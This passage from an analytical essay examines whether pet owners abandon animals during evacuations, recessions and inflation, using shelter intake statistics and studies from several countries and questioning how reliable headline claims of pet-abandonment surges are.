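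Other owners arranged their own routes out with their pets. Rahul Sethuram, an American software engineer, would not leave without his dog Leo, but neither the commercial airlines he tried nor a US evacuation flight would take the dog. After several weeks in Dubai, he paid about 12,500 euros for a seat on a shared private jet to Munich, according to Khaleej Times' *مقيم في دبي ينقل كلبه بطائرة خاصة إلى أوروبا* (2026). He estimated that this was 30 to 40 per cent above the usual price. Christie McHale, a property consultant, was at the airport when airlines cancelled three flights. She later flew to Madrid with her two small dogs in the hold, drove to Calais and took the Channel Tunnel to England.

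Missiles were still falling when a woman quoted by Dawn said she would stay with her animals "till the roof came down" rather than leave them on the street. Reporters looked for striking cases, both of owners who abandoned pets and of owners who stayed with them, so someone who stayed at home with a cat without incident was less likely to be covered. The number of people who remained in the UAE because of a pet is as uncertain as the number of pets left behind.

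#### After the ceasefire

The war had reached a ceasefire by late April, but pets continued to turn up in the streets. In June, rescuers blamed rising costs, impulse adoption and overbreeding, as well as owners who left the country (Khaleej Times, *‘They never chose this’*, 2026). In July, Dubai opened a shelter for up to 200 cats, and people flocked to adopt them (Al Shouk, *Dubai’s new animal shelter draws crowds eager to adopt stray cats*, 2026). By October, Six Hounds, an Al Ain shelter with 224 animals, was facing closure (Palat, *Al Ain animal shelter Six Hounds may shut down*, 2026). The same month, Sharjah's municipality issued a warning after more people abandoned animals near its pet market (Madhyamam, *Strict Action on Abandoning Pets*, 2026). More shelter places would help owners who have to give up a pet, but not those trying to take a dog on an evacuation flight.

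### How much depended on the route

Ukrainians near the front were in far greater danger than most people in Dubai, yet many left with their pets. They could travel by train, by car or on foot to a land border where officials had relaxed the rules for pets. A Dubai resident who wanted to take a pet to London needed a flight with space for it in the hold. This difference alone could explain much of the contrast, even if both groups were equally fond of their animals.

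The contrast between countries is still loose, because Ukrainians may have been more attached to their pets than people on two-year contracts in Dubai, and there are no survival rates for either group. The two kinds of flight to Greece are easier to compare, because the passengers left the same country in the same month. Emirates' special flights carried no pets, while the Aegean flight carried 45. Koukoulommati was equally devoted to her cats on both occasions, and the only difference was whether the airline would take them.

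The Aegean flight shows that transport can help owners who have already refused to leave without an animal, but it is weaker evidence about people who had left one behind two weeks earlier. Some of them would surely have taken a seat for the dog if anyone had offered one, while others may have passed up alternatives. Malay Mail reports that Gouri, the kennel owner, urged people to seek help instead of abandoning pets and said that flexible boarding and foster networks still existed, although many shelters were full. An owner who ties a dog to a lamppost without calling any of these services may have panicked, or may not have cared much for the dog.

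The share of pets that escape a disaster is a poor measure of how much their owners loved them. In New Orleans, a devoted owner without a car could lose a dog because a rescue boat didn't allow pets, while a neighbour with a truck could take a dog he barely liked.

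## Do owners give up more pets in a recession?

Shelter counts mostly show smaller changes than the wave of abandoned pets that newspapers report in each downturn, and sometimes they show a fall. Someone who has lost a job usually has months in which to cut other spending, fall behind with the rent or ask a relative to take the animal, while an owner fleeing a war may have an hour to decide what to do.

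### "Foreclosure pets"

When American lenders began repossessing homes in large numbers in 2007, estate agents and inspectors found cats and dogs locked inside some of them. The veterinary magazine dvm360 reported that more than a million pets were at risk of becoming homeless. The underlying estimate, from the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (ASPCA), was 500,000 to 1 million.

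The ASPCA based its estimate on the risk of foreclosure. About one home in 171 was in danger of it, and about 63 per cent of households had a pet. With some 115 million households in the country, roughly 670,000 homes were threatened, 420,000 of them with pets. At one or two animals per home, the total falls within the ASPCA's range. The charity had in effect estimated how many pets lived in threatened homes. Owners would give up that many only if nearly all those families lost their homes and then gave up every animal. In that case, the ASPCA thought, relinquishments could add 10 to 20 per cent to the five million animals that entered shelters each year.

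Foreclosures turned out to be far more common than that. *Give Me Shelter* (Nowicki 2011) cites testimony to Congress that banks foreclosed on five to six million homes from 2007 to 2009. At the same rate of pet ownership, more than three million of those households had pets. If each had taken one animal to a shelter, national intake would have risen by over a fifth in each of those three years. Nobody could check whether this happened, because there were no national statistics on how many pets owners gave up.

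Reporters relied on local figures instead. Detroit's came from the Michigan Humane Society, whose cruelty investigators responded to more than 1,300 complaints of abandonment in 2007. dvm360's *Animal relinquishments climb with housing forclosures* (2008) reports that this was 24 per cent more than in 2006, 70 per cent more than in 2005 and 151 per cent more than in 2004. These percentages imply about 520 complaints in 2004, 760 in 2005 and 1,050 in 2006. Complaints had been growing by 250 or so a year since well before the recession began in December 2007, and they did not jump as foreclosures spread. Hardship may still have been a cause, because Michigan's car industry was already shedding jobs in those years. The number of complaints may also exceed the number of abandoned pets, since two neighbours can ring about the same dog.

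On the other side of the state, owners gave up 2,998 pets to the Kent County Humane Society in the year to February 2006 and 4,872 in the year to February 2008, a rise of 63 per cent. This is better evidence than Detroit's because it is a count of actual animals, although it comes from one shelter and mostly from before the recession.

The Sacramento figure is much weaker evidence. Nowicki reports that the city's animal charity had 176 pets in its shelter in December 2007, compared with 78 a year earlier. Those figures cover a single month, and a shelter can also fill up because animals wait longer for a new home. Other rises she lists include 900 animals taken in by a Boston charity in 2008, about 300 more than the year before, and 50 per cent more dogs given up in Fresno in 2009. The Boston charity also lost about a quarter of its endowment in the stock market and closed three of its shelters.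 When a shelter closes, others nearby can take in more animals even if owners are not giving up more pets.

The United States has thousands of shelters, and in any year a reporter could probably find dozens where intake had jumped. Shelters where intake hasn't risen don't contact newspapers. The local rises show that some shelters were under strain, but not what happened across the country.

### Turlock and Chicago

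In *Was pet relinquishment related to foreclosure?*, Morris and Steffler (2011) studied Turlock, a small city in California's Central Valley, the region with the highest foreclosure rates in the country in 2008. Because they didn't trust the reasons owners gave to shelter staff, they compared the addresses of 235 foreclosures, from the county recorder's office, with those of 248 relinquishments at the city's animal shelter. Only one address matched, although foreclosures and relinquishments were concentrated in the same districts.

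At the national rate of pet ownership, about 148 of the 235 foreclosed homes would have had a pet, so roughly one such household in 150 appears on the shelter's list. Some families may have moved out first and given the shelter a later address, but even if ten times as many had handed over an animal, more than nine in ten would have done something else with it. Todd (2020), in *How will the economic fallout of COVID-19 affect pets?*, takes the matching districts as a sign that economic hardship in general leads to relinquishment. That may be right, but poor districts probably have more of both problems in good years too. Morris and Steffler studied a single year, so their map can't show whether relinquishment had risen.

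In *Impact of the Economic Recession on Companion Animal Relinquishment, Adoption, and Euthanasia*, Weng and Hart (2012) studied eleven years of records from the Anti-Cruelty Society, a Chicago shelter. They used the figures for 2000 to 2007 to project what would have happened without a recession, then compared the projection with the actual figures for 2008 to 2010.

Comparing relinquishments with a projection can give a different answer from comparing them with the previous year. Suppose owners handed in 1,000 dogs in 2000 and 50 fewer each year after that, reaching 650 in 2007. If that trend continued, 600 would arrive in 2008. If 630 arrive instead, that is 20 fewer than in 2007 but 30, or 5 per cent, more than projected, and the recession may be responsible for those extra 30 dogs.

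Weng and Hart concluded that the recession had little effect on whether people gave up pets they already owned, except for old dogs. According to Faunalytics' *Companion Animal Issues*, a summary of the study, owners relinquished significantly more dogs aged eight or over than the trend predicted. The number of younger dogs given up was also above the projection, but less clearly, and the number of cats was below it at all ages. Staff recorded cost as a reason more often than before, especially for dogs. These findings fit the cost of keeping each animal, since dogs eat more than cats and old dogs run up vets' bills.

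Adoptions changed more than relinquishments. Fewer people than expected adopted an animal, and the shortfall was larger for dogs than for cats. The shelter killed more dogs and fewer cats than expected from the trend.

The study has two weaknesses that could hide a larger effect on owners. People may have taken their pets to other Chicago shelters. Weng and Hart also counted 2007 as a normal year, but Nowicki cites a newspaper report that intake at Chicago-area shelters spiked that year, as the mortgage crisis began. If intake at the Anti-Cruelty Society spiked too, the projection for 2008 was too high, and the study would have counted some of the extra animals as normal intake.

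### Spain's long slump

Spain's crisis was deeper and longer than America's. Unemployment rose from about 11 per cent in 2008 to 26 per cent in 2013. Fatjó and colleagues surveyed shelters and town councils across the country for each of those years except 2011, and estimated the dog population by telephone. Dividing the number of dogs that entered shelters by the estimated population gives the rate per 100 dogs.

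| Year | Dogs in Spain | Dogs entering shelters | Entering per 100 dogs | Adopted (%) | Killed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 4,764,000 | 118,227 | 2.48 | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| 2009 | 4,674,000 | 115,879 | 2.48 | 39.2 | 15.5 |
| 2010 | 4,993,000 | 109,074 | 2.18 | 44.8 | 15.6 |
| 2012 | 5,268,000 | 110,809 | 2.10 | 50.9 | 10.7 |
| 2013 | 5,524,000 | 108,303 | 1.96 | 46.9 | 6.3 |

The rate for dogs fell by about a fifth while unemployment more than doubled. Part of the fall depends on the telephone survey, which is too small to measure growth in the dog population precisely. But if the population had not grown at all, the 2013 rate would still have been 2.27. The rate for cats also fell, from 1.16 per 100 in 2008 to 1.00 in 2013.

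On these figures, about 98 of every 100 Spanish dogs stayed out of shelters in 2013, when a quarter of the workforce was unemployed. This is a rough and generous measure of how well owners held on to their dogs, because the 98 include any dogs that were killed privately by their owners or abandoned and never picked up.

Fatjó and colleagues still see signs of the crisis in their data. They cite unpublished surveys that put dog intake at 94,063 in 1998, 94,664 in 2000 and 98,803 in 2004. Shelters took in about 10 per cent more dogs in 2013 than in 2004, but all of that rise had happened by 2008, when intake was higher still, and Spain's economy was growing until the middle of that year. Nobody can work out the 2004 intake rate for dogs without an estimate of how many dogs there were. Cat intake rose from 14,097 in 2004 to 38,631 in 2008. Spaniards are unlikely to have become nearly three times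 as ready to give up a cat in four mostly prosperous years. More likely, the surveys reached more shelters or shelters accepted more cats.

The reasons that shelters reported are a second sign. Money and related problems, such as losing a job or moving house, accounted for 26.9 per cent of cases in 2010 and 30.3 per cent in 2013. But strays rose from 60.7 to 67.5 per cent of arrivals over the same period, which implies that the number of dogs and cats relinquished by owners fell from about 57,000 to 46,000. If the percentages for money and related problems apply to those totals, the number of animals given up for these reasons also fell, from some 15,300 to 14,000.

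The number of strays rose over the same three years, from about 88,000 to 96,000. The rise is worrying because some owners may have found the shelter full and left their dog in the street. But other owners were looking for a lost dog. Shelters returned about 2,800 more dogs to their owners, enough to account for more than a third of the extra strays.

### Denmark's two decades of records

The longest series comes from a shelter in Aarhus, Denmark. In *Owner-Related Reasons Matter more than Behavioural Problems*, Jensen, Sandøe and Nielsen (2020) examined all the shelter's records from 1996 to 2017 and found 3,559 relinquishments of dogs and 3,374 of cats, an average of 162 and 153 a year. Dog relinquishments fell by about 3 per cent a year, enough to nearly halve the number over the period, while cat relinquishments stayed roughly level.

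Jensen and colleagues looked for steady trends in the reasons owners gave for giving up pets and found none. Denmark's economy shrank sharply in 2009, in the middle of their series, but they weren't testing for the effect of a recession, and their method could easily miss a two-year rise. They more or less acknowledge this when they discuss how much the yearly shares vary. None of their seven categories of reasons covers money, so a family that moved to a cheaper flat would appear under housing.

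They attribute the fall in dogs handed to shelters partly to the internet. Owners can now sell unwanted dogs online, and dogs fetch a good price in Denmark because the law restricts commercial breeders and bans pet shops from selling dogs. A dog sold this way still loses its home, but it goes to someone who wanted it enough to pay.

Shelter policies can have a much larger effect on intake than the economy. *Shelters Reflect but Cannot Solve Underlying Problems with Relinquished and Stray Animals* (Sandøe, Jensen and colleagues, 2019) covers shelters that took in about 90 per cent of Denmark's shelter animals. Between 2004 and 2017, their annual intake of dogs fell from around 2,000 to 1,550, while that of cats rose from 3,100 to more than 11,000. Taken alone, the cat totals could be misread as a dramatic change in how Danes treat their cats.

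The number of cats that owners relinquished hardly changed. Nearly all the growth in intake was in strays, though there probably weren't more strays on the streets. Drivers and passers-by reported 3,259 cats hit by vehicles in 2012 and 2,166 in 2018, although traffic had increased. Charities had expanded their shelters, and around 2011 the largest of them set up a national hotline that people could call to have a cat in distress collected for free. Shelters found homes for more than three times as many cats as before, but the share they killed also rose, from about 15 to 29 per cent, or from under 500 cats a year to more than 3,000.

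### From the pandemic to 2026

American unemployment reached nearly 15 per cent in April 2020, but fewer animals entered shelters that year than in the year before. *Trends in Intake and Outcome Data From U.S. Animal Shelters* reports that intake fell by 25 per cent across the shelters in its data, from about 3.5 million animals to 2.6 million. *Animal Shelters' Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a survey of 14 shelters in the north-eastern states, found that owners also gave up fewer animals, though shelter staff had feared the opposite. The survey cites larger figures from a software company's records, which show relinquishments falling by 20 per cent for cats and 24 per cent for dogs.

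This is weak evidence that owners were loyal to their pets. *Trends in Intake and Outcome Data From U.S. Animal Shelters* explains that the national association of animal control agencies had told its members to suspend all but emergency relinquishments. Many owners who wanted to give up a pet in April 2020 had nowhere to take it. Those who kept their pets also had government cheques, more time at home with them and, in many places, protection from eviction.

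High inflation followed in 2022, along with new stories about owners who couldn't afford pet food. Phillips-Donaldson (2022) checked these stories against Shelter Animals Count, a national database. Intake in the first half of 2022 was 2.9 per cent higher than a year earlier but 14.4 per cent lower than in 2019. Dog intake rose faster than cat intake, by 4.5 per cent, but was still 17.4 per cent below its 2019 level. Some shelters had barely reopened in 2021, so comparing 2022 only with that year would make the increase look like the start of a crisis.

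In 2025, the latest full year, the United States was not in recession, but many households were complaining about prices. ASPCA's *Shelter Animals Count Releases 2025 Annual Data Report* says shelters took in 5.8 million cats and dogs from the community, 121,000 (2 per cent) fewer than in 2024. Adoptions rose by 0.7 per cent to 4.2 million.

In August 2026 American public radio reported that more people were giving up their cats and dogs because of inflation. *People are giving up their pets due to costs* (Prakash, 2026) said that about 1.3 million animals had arrived in shelters and rescues in 2025, up 3 per cent. Two weeks later the network added a clarification that the figure covered animals moving between shelters and rescues. The total therefore includes transferred animals whose owners may have lost them months earlier.

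The people in the story had real troubles. The director of a Wichita rescue group described desperate callers, some of whom threatened to shoot a pet if she didn't take it. The same month, a Maryland shelter reported 6 per cent more surrenders than in earlier years, according to CBS News' *Maryland animal shelters asking for help as pet surrenders rise*. Things could still have got worse in many towns while the national figure fell by 2 per cent.

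National counts are now accurate enough to show a jump of the size the ASPCA forecast in 2008. They would probably miss a rise of a few per cent in the number of owners who want to give up a pet, because full shelters put some of those owners on waiting lists and others find their pet a new home online. None of the counts includes healthy dogs that vets kill at the owner's request and that never enter a shelter.

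### Britain's record number of reports

British headlines have been more alarming. The RSPCA's emergency line took 84,948 reports of neglected animals in 2025, up from 67,287 in 2024, according to OnTheWight's *RSPCA neglect reports rise 26%* (2026). Vet Times (2025) reported a 23 per cent rise in incidents of abandonment. In October 2026, the RSPCA asked the government for tax relief on pet food and vets' bills, arguing that many cases of neglect followed directly from owners' finances (Vet Times, *RSPCA makes pre-Budget plea for pet owner help*, 2026).

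The timing doesn't fit that explanation very well. The RSPCA took 305,662 neglect reports from 2021 to 2025. Subtracting the 2024 and 2025 figures leaves an average of about 51,000 a year for 2021 to 2023. British inflation peaked during that period, at 11 per cent in October 2022. Reports rose to two-thirds above that average after inflation had come down. The effect may have been delayed if families used up their savings first.

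The rise also slowed late in the year. By the end of October 2025 there had been more than 73,000 neglect reports, 30 per cent more than at the same point in 2024, and the charity's officials said they feared for the winter. But the full-year figures imply that reports in November and December were less than 10 per cent higher than a year before.

A report means that a member of the public believes something is wrong. Several people can report the same thin dog, one call can concern thirty cats, and a cat reported as abandoned may have a home nearby. The number of reports also depends on how easy they are to make and how much people have been hearing about cruelty. South Korea's civil rights commission analysed 30,337 animal welfare complaints from October 2023 to September 2026 and found that complaints rose sharply in months when a notorious case was in the news, according to The Korea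 Times' *Watchdog says animal abuse accounts for 60% of animal welfare complaints* (2026).

The RSPCA may have changed how people can contact it or how it classifies their calls, although none of its announcements mentions this. The figures suggest such a change because nearly every kind of report rose together. Cruelty calls rose by 22 per cent, from 17,260 to 21,117, according to Nation.Cymru's *RSPCA Cymru reports 31% rise in summer animal cruelty calls*. Reports of cruelty to wild birds in July and August doubled from 179 to 359, according to Webb (2026) in *Summer wild bird cruelty cases ‘doubled in 2025’, RSPCA reveals*. Hardship among owners can't explain the rise in bird reports, because wild birds have no owners. The bird figures are small, though, and more boys with catapults could explain them.

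Vet Times' *RSPCA issues cat crisis warning* (2026) gives 37,392 reports about cats from May to September 2025, up from 25,135 in the same months of 2024. Incidents involving healthy stray cats rose by 190 per cent. The number of stray cats in England and Wales can't have nearly tripled in a year, so most of that rise must come from changes in what people reported or how staff recorded it. The same article, from mid-July 2026, gives a count of more than 6,300 cat incidents since May, whereas the average over those five months of 2025 was almost 7,500 a month. Unless the 2026 count stopped in early June, either reports had fallen steeply or the two figures measure different things.

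More than 20,000 cats entered the RSPCA's care in 2025. The charity says more animals are coming in, especially cats, but its announcement gives no figure for the year before. Older British counts show no surge after the financial crisis. *Demographics and economic burden of un-owned cats and dogs in the UK* gives 121,693 stray dogs collected by local councils in 2010. Fatjó and colleagues cite 126,100 for 2011 and 110,000 for 2014.

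### How shelters fill when owners are no less loyal

Shelter staff who say they have never been so full are usually right, even in years when intake falls. The number of animals in a shelter depends on how many arrive and how long each one stays. If three dogs arrive every day and stay for 30 days on average, the shelter needs 90 kennels. If fewer people adopt and the average stay rises to 40 days, it needs 120, even though owners are giving up no more dogs than before.

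A small fall in adoptions can cause a large rise in the number of animals a shelter kills. A full shelter might take in 1,000 dogs a year, return 200 to their owners, find homes for 700 and kill the remaining 100. If adoptions fell by a tenth, to 630, and the shelter had nowhere to send the other 70 dogs, it would kill 170, an increase of 70 per cent. Local reporters would reasonably write about the killing, and many readers would conclude that owners were giving up more pets, even though the shelter had taken in the same number of dogs.

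Hard times are more likely to put people off adopting a dog than to make them give one up. Someone who has owned a dog for six years is attached to it and will put up with a good deal to keep it. Someone visiting a shelter has no such attachment yet, so in the terms used earlier, *w* is still small, and a modest rise in the expected cost is enough to stop them adopting. They have broken no promise to any animal, but the result for a dog left in the shelter can be the same as if an owner had abandoned it.

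Unlike Chicago, Spain does not fit this account. Spanish shelters found homes for about 35,000 dogs in 2008 and 51,000 in 2013, deep in the slump. Over the same period, the number they killed fell from around 17,000 to fewer than 7,000. Thrift doesn't seem to explain the rise in adoptions, because adopters became less likely to say they had chosen a shelter dog because it was cheaper than buying one. They most often said they had become aware of abandonment. Some regions had also banned shelters from killing animals to control numbers, which gave staff a strong reason to find homes for them. A recession can reduce adoptions, but a determined campaign may more than make up for it.

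American shelters have been filling slowly since 2021. Shelter Animals Count, quoted by Phillips-Donaldson, attributed the 2022 increase to fewer animals leaving than entering month after month. In 2025 the difference added an estimated 147,000 animals to the shelter population, according to YourUpdateTV's *‘Kitten Lady’ Hannah Shaw Joins Hill's Pet Nutrition* (2026), a pet-food company's press release for an adoption campaign. ASPCA (2026), announcing its own campaign, says many shelters are at capacity and dogs in particular are often waiting longer for a home.

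Shelters were full in 2025, but by one estimate they killed about 396,000 cats and dogs, over 34,000 fewer than in 2024. The estimate comes from Best Friends Animal Society, a charity that campaigns against killing in shelters, and is reported in GreaterGood's *Cities Across America Push To End Preventable Shelter Deaths*. The charity had recent figures for more than 80 per cent of the nearly 4,000 shelters in its report and estimated the rest, according to its *New Data Shows Sharpest Drop in U.S. Animal Shelter Deaths Since 2020*. Shelter Animals Count gives 757,000 "non-live outcomes" for the same year, but that category also includes animals that died of illness or went missing in care, and those whose owners brought them in to be killed. Crowding does not necessarily lead to more killing, because shelters can also keep animals longer, send them elsewhere or turn owners away.

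From January to June 2026, Los Angeles city shelters killed nearly 900 kittens, 43 per cent more than in the same months of 2025, and 1,142 older cats, a rise of 32 per cent. The number of dogs killed rose by 2 per cent. Kitten intake rose by only 8 per cent, from 4,823 to 5,215, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Euthanasia rates of cats and kittens are on the rise* (2026). Much of the rise in kitten deaths was due to timing. Kitten intake in April was 30 per cent higher than a year before, and the extra kittens arrived before the volunteers who foster newborn litters were ready for them.

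Many of those kittens were born outdoors and had never had an owner, but money still played a part. Los Angeles had raised the value of its free neutering vouchers for cats from 70 to 120 dollars without increasing the budget, so it issued fewer of them. Vets had also become more expensive and harder to find. LBC's *Cat rescue charities at 'breaking point' over lower neutering rates* reports that the share of pet cats in Britain that are neutered fell from 88 per cent in 2020 to 79 per cent in 2026. The share that can still breed has therefore nearly doubled. An owner who keeps her cat through a bad year but puts off paying to have it neutered may end up sending a litter of five to the shelter.

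## Which pets are given up, and by whom

Even in poor districts most owners keep their pets, so lack of money can't be the whole reason a particular household gives one up. One owner may take a dog to the shelter because he never grew fond of it, while another may give up a dog she loves because she can't pay for its operation. Shelters count both dogs the same way in their totals, so researchers have to ask the owners why they gave them up.

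### At the door of a Los Angeles shelter

*Risk Factors for Dog Relinquishment to a Los Angeles Municipal Animal Shelter* (Dolan, Scotto and colleagues, 2015) compared 166 people who had come to give up a dog at a city shelter in South Los Angeles with 125 dog owners from the same area who were using a free or low-cost neutering service. ASPCA interviewers stopped people outside the shelter in the summer of 2014, before they went in. Nearly three-quarters of each group lived in poverty, so a difference in income probably doesn't explain why one group was giving up their dogs.

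Most people giving up a dog said they were emotionally attached to it. The other 19 per cent were neutral, compared with 8 per cent of other owners, and nobody in either group denied being attached. Weak attachment therefore went with a higher risk of giving up a dog, but it can explain only a minority of the cases. The answers could be wrong in either direction. People about to hand over a dog have reason to tell an animal charity's interviewer that they love it, but those who have spent weeks preparing to lose it may already have begun to detach themselves.

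The groups differed more clearly in their stress at home. Of the people giving up a dog, 22 per cent rated their stress over the past three months at one of the top two points on a six-point scale, and 13 per cent reported none. Among the other owners, 9 per cent chose one of the top two points and 42 per cent reported none. The dog may have caused some of this stress, through illness or a vet's bill the owner could not afford.

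Of the 162 people who explained why they were giving up their dog, 115 (71 per cent) mentioned being unable to pay for something. (The paper's abstract gives 76.9 per cent, which doesn't match its table.) Medical problems came up most often, in 46 of these cases. Another 22 owners couldn't pay for neutering, which Los Angeles requires by law, and 19 of them had received an official notice to comply. Only eight people blamed the dog's behaviour without mentioning money.

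Four in five of these 166 owners knew of no services for their dog. Only 26 had heard of free neutering, although a clinic on the shelter's site offered it free or cheaply, and three knew of the charity, also on the site, that helped people keep their pets. Most (139) had tried nothing else before going to the shelter. When the interviewer told them about the charity, 146 chose to find out what it could do, and 17 still gave up the dog.

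An owner decides whether to keep a pet based on the cost she expects, which may differ from the actual cost. Suppose she will accept up to 5 units of hardship to keep her dog. She expects paying for neutering to cause 6, so she takes the dog to a shelter, unaware that the clinic next door would have reduced the hardship to 1. She was attached enough to the dog to keep it at the actual price. Some Londoners in 1939 also acted on a false belief, in their case about what would happen to their animals.

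### Poor districts and poor households

Larger studies use postcodes as a proxy for owners' income, which shelters rarely record. *Association of Socioeconomic Status and Reasons for Companion Animal Relinquishment* (McDowall, Hazel and colleagues, 2024) covers 46,820 cats and dogs given up to five Australian shelters between July 2018 and June 2023. Housing was the main recorded reason in 31.2 per cent of cases and financial constraints in 11.2 per cent. Financial constraints were the recorded reason for 12.3 per cent of animals from the poorer half of postcodes and 9.4 per cent of those from the richer half.

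Like many shelter databases, this one allowed only one reason per animal. A tenant who could not afford a flat that allows dogs would probably be recorded under housing, so money must have played a part in more than 11 per cent of cases. But housing was also the most common reason in the richer half of postcodes, at 29.5 per cent. A landlord who bans dogs, like an airline that won't carry them, can leave even a devoted owner unable to keep one.

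McDowall and colleagues attributed 86 per cent of cases to "human factors", a category that covers hardship but also people who had bought a pet on impulse or found that it grew too big. These and similar "ownership decisions" made up 16.2 per cent of all cases and are the category in the records closest to weak or fading affection. Housing and money together accounted for 42 per cent. The labels are too crude to support an exact ratio between the two groups, particularly as people giving up a pet tend to blame someone else.

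Sixty-four per cent of the animals came from the poorer half of postcodes. Some of this gap may come from where shelters are. Large shelters in Australia tend to be in poorer areas, while small rescue groups often rehome pets in richer ones, and many small groups had no usable records.

American records show a wider gap, but much of it comes from strays and animals seized by the authorities. In *Examining the Relationship Between Social Vulnerability and Animal Shelter Intakes and Outcomes*, the most disadvantaged fifth of areas had 22 per cent of the population but 47 per cent of the animals entering shelters. The gap was smaller for pets that owners had handed in. Households without a sound fence lose dogs more easily and may be unable to pay the fee to get them back, but neither problem shows that poor owners are more willing to give up a pet.

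In South Korea, a parliamentary research service blamed vets' fees for a rise in abandoned animals. Rah and Choi (2023), in *Are Veterinary Costs and Socioeconomic Status Risk Factors for Companion Animal Relinquishment*, tested the claim by comparing prices in 128 regions with the number of abandoned or lost animals in public shelters, 94,490 in 2020 and 84,122 in 2021. Vets' prices alone accounted for 8 to 10 per cent of the variation between regions. Three economic indicators, including the number of people on unemployment benefit, accounted for 28 to 30 per cent. The five best predictors from both sets together accounted for about 39 per cent.

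These results do little to explain why anyone gave up a dog. Rah and Choi used the total numbers of abandoned and lost animals and of unemployed people in each region, rather than the number of animals per household or per pet and the unemployment rate. More populous regions will tend to have higher totals for both, even if no unemployed owner abandons a dog. Regions where X-rays cost more had more abandoned and lost animals, but those where vaccinations cost more had fewer, which Rah and Choi could not explain.

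### New pets and old ones

How long an owner has had a pet may matter as much as money. *Companion animal adoption and relinquishment during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Carroll, Torjussen and Reeve, 2022) reports an August 2020 survey of 3,945 current and former owners, mostly in Britain and the United States, recruited through a website that pays research participants. Those who had acquired their pet in the six months before the pandemic were about three times as likely to have given it up, or considered doing so, as those who had owned one for longer. Those who acquired a pet after the pandemic began were about twice as likely.

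Only 21 of these people had parted with a pet by the first survey, while 168 had thought about it, so the comparison is mostly about people who had considered parting with a pet. Fourteen of the 21 had given the pet to a new owner, three had taken it to a shelter and four had found someone to look after it temporarily. Nobody chose the answer that the animal "was let loose", but Carroll and colleagues point out that people may not have wanted to admit it.

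Judging by the survey's percentages, ten of the 21 pets had been acquired recently. They made up 1.8 per cent of the roughly 560 recently acquired pets, compared with 0.3 per cent for those acquired earlier. The difference is large, but it is based on only ten animals. Three of the 21 had come from people who wanted only temporary care for them, so returning them may always have been the plan.

Newly acquired pets could be at greater risk of being given up even if owners' affection never grew with time. Suppose 100 people buy puppies and ten of the buyers are unsuited to keeping a dog. If those ten give up their dogs in the first year, the other 90 will look very loyal in the second, although they are no fonder of their dogs than before. Affection probably does grow, but comparing new owners with established ones can't show by how much.

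Faunalytics' *The Complexities Of Companion Animal Surrender* divides people who gave up an animal into three groups: those in hardship, those with a newly acquired animal and those who couldn't live with its behaviour. Of the people with new animals, 55 per cent had looked for help to keep them, so new owners who give up a pet have not necessarily been careless. The figure was 46 per cent for those in hardship and 14 per cent for those with behaviour complaints. Among the owners in hardship, 65 per cent had found the animal a new home themselves and tried nothing else, as one would expect if they still cared about it but hardship outweighed their affection. Fading affection fits the behaviour group better, though some of them may have been living with a dangerous dog.

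Older dogs face a different risk. In Los Angeles, dogs aged six or over made up 31 per cent of those whose owners meant to give them up, but 9 per cent of the comparison group. That group came from a neutering clinic, which tends to treat young, healthy dogs, so the real difference must be smaller. The pattern is still consistent with the Chicago finding that the recession had a small effect overall, with old dogs the main exception. Many of these owners had presumably had their dogs for years. They may be willing to put up with the inconveniences that lead people to give up new puppies, but still be unable to afford an operation.

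None of these studies directly compares length of ownership with income as a predictor of giving up a pet. Carroll and colleagues left income out of their model, Dolan and colleagues deliberately chose groups with similar incomes, and the Australian records give the animal's age but not its time in the home. The effects are roughly similar in size. New pets were at two to three times the risk of others in the pandemic survey, and the odds of giving up a dog in Los Angeles were 2.3 times as high for people on public assistance. But the survey mostly counted people who had thought about giving up a pet, while the Los Angeles study counted people who came to a shelter to do so, so there is no good reason to rank one predictor above the other.

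In the pandemic survey, 44 per cent of people who had given up a pet or considered it cited money, the most common reason. Fear of catching COVID-19 from the animal came second. A third of those who had only considered giving up a pet cited this fear, compared with four of the 21 who had done so. Few people acted on it, perhaps because they could wait and see, as most Londoners had done in 1938.

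### What owners cut before they give up a pet

Far more people consider giving up a pet than do it. In an American survey in February 2023, 24 per cent of owners said they had considered it in the past year for financial reasons, according to HumanePro's *A better approach to pet surrenders*. Yet national figures showed that the rate at which owners gave up animals had stayed steady, so many families must have found the money elsewhere.

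In late February and early March 2026, YouGov polled 4,440 British adults for PDSA. The charity, which buried many pets at Ilford in 1939, now runs hospitals for the pets of people who can't afford a vet. In PDSA's *Pet Health Inequality Report* (2026), 9 per cent of pet owners said they had cut back on essentials such as food, heating or travel in the last two years to care for their pet. But 5 per cent said they would have to have their pet put to sleep if it needed unexpected surgery.

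The percentages are shares of pet owners, who make up 47 per cent of British adults according to PDSA's *CHARITY WARNS* (2026). Vet Times (2026), which rounds the 9 per cent up to 10, could mislead readers on this point because it describes a survey of around 4,500 adults. About 2,090 of those adults would be pet owners, of whom some 190 had cut back on essentials and 100 expected to have the pet killed. PDSA also counts people who keep hamsters, mice and chickens as pet owners, and few of them would pay for an operation even when they could afford one.

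The first percentage is based on what people remember doing, and the second on what they expect to do in a situation that may never arise. Only 36 per cent of owners said they could pay for unexpected surgery. Even if none of the others could, the owners who expected to have the pet killed would make up about one in 13 of those unable to pay. They may still have been fond of the pet, since killing an animal may be the kindest thing left for an owner who can't afford to have it treated.

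Owners also seem to protect pets from cuts at first. Vet Times' *Dog welfare concerns as owners seek to cut costs* (2026) describes a study of 770 people who had bought puppies during the pandemic. By the dog's third birthday, 36 per cent said that rising living costs had hurt their household income, but only 12.4 per cent had changed the dog's care to save money. However, most of the sample had above-average incomes, and people who had already given up their puppy were unlikely to be in it.

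*The Concerns, Difficulties, and Stressors of Caring for Pets during COVID-19* (Applebaum, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2020) cites research on people so attached to a pet that they refuse to part with it to get housing. These owners may keep their pet but go without a home. Such a case appears in shelter records as a success, if it appears at all.

### Paying to keep pets at home

An owner who comes to a shelter to give up a dog, but keeps it once someone else pays the vet, still cares about it and was giving it up because of the cost. Several charities have tried helping with such costs. HumanePro describes an ASPCA programme in Los Angeles County that gives owners vouchers for treatment, neutering, boarding, licence fees and fence repairs. The ASPCA reported that the programme had helped 10,000 animals since 2014, the last of them an 11-year-old pit bull called Bebé, whose owner couldn't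 afford to have her tumours removed. That total doesn't show how many of the animals would otherwise have lost their homes.

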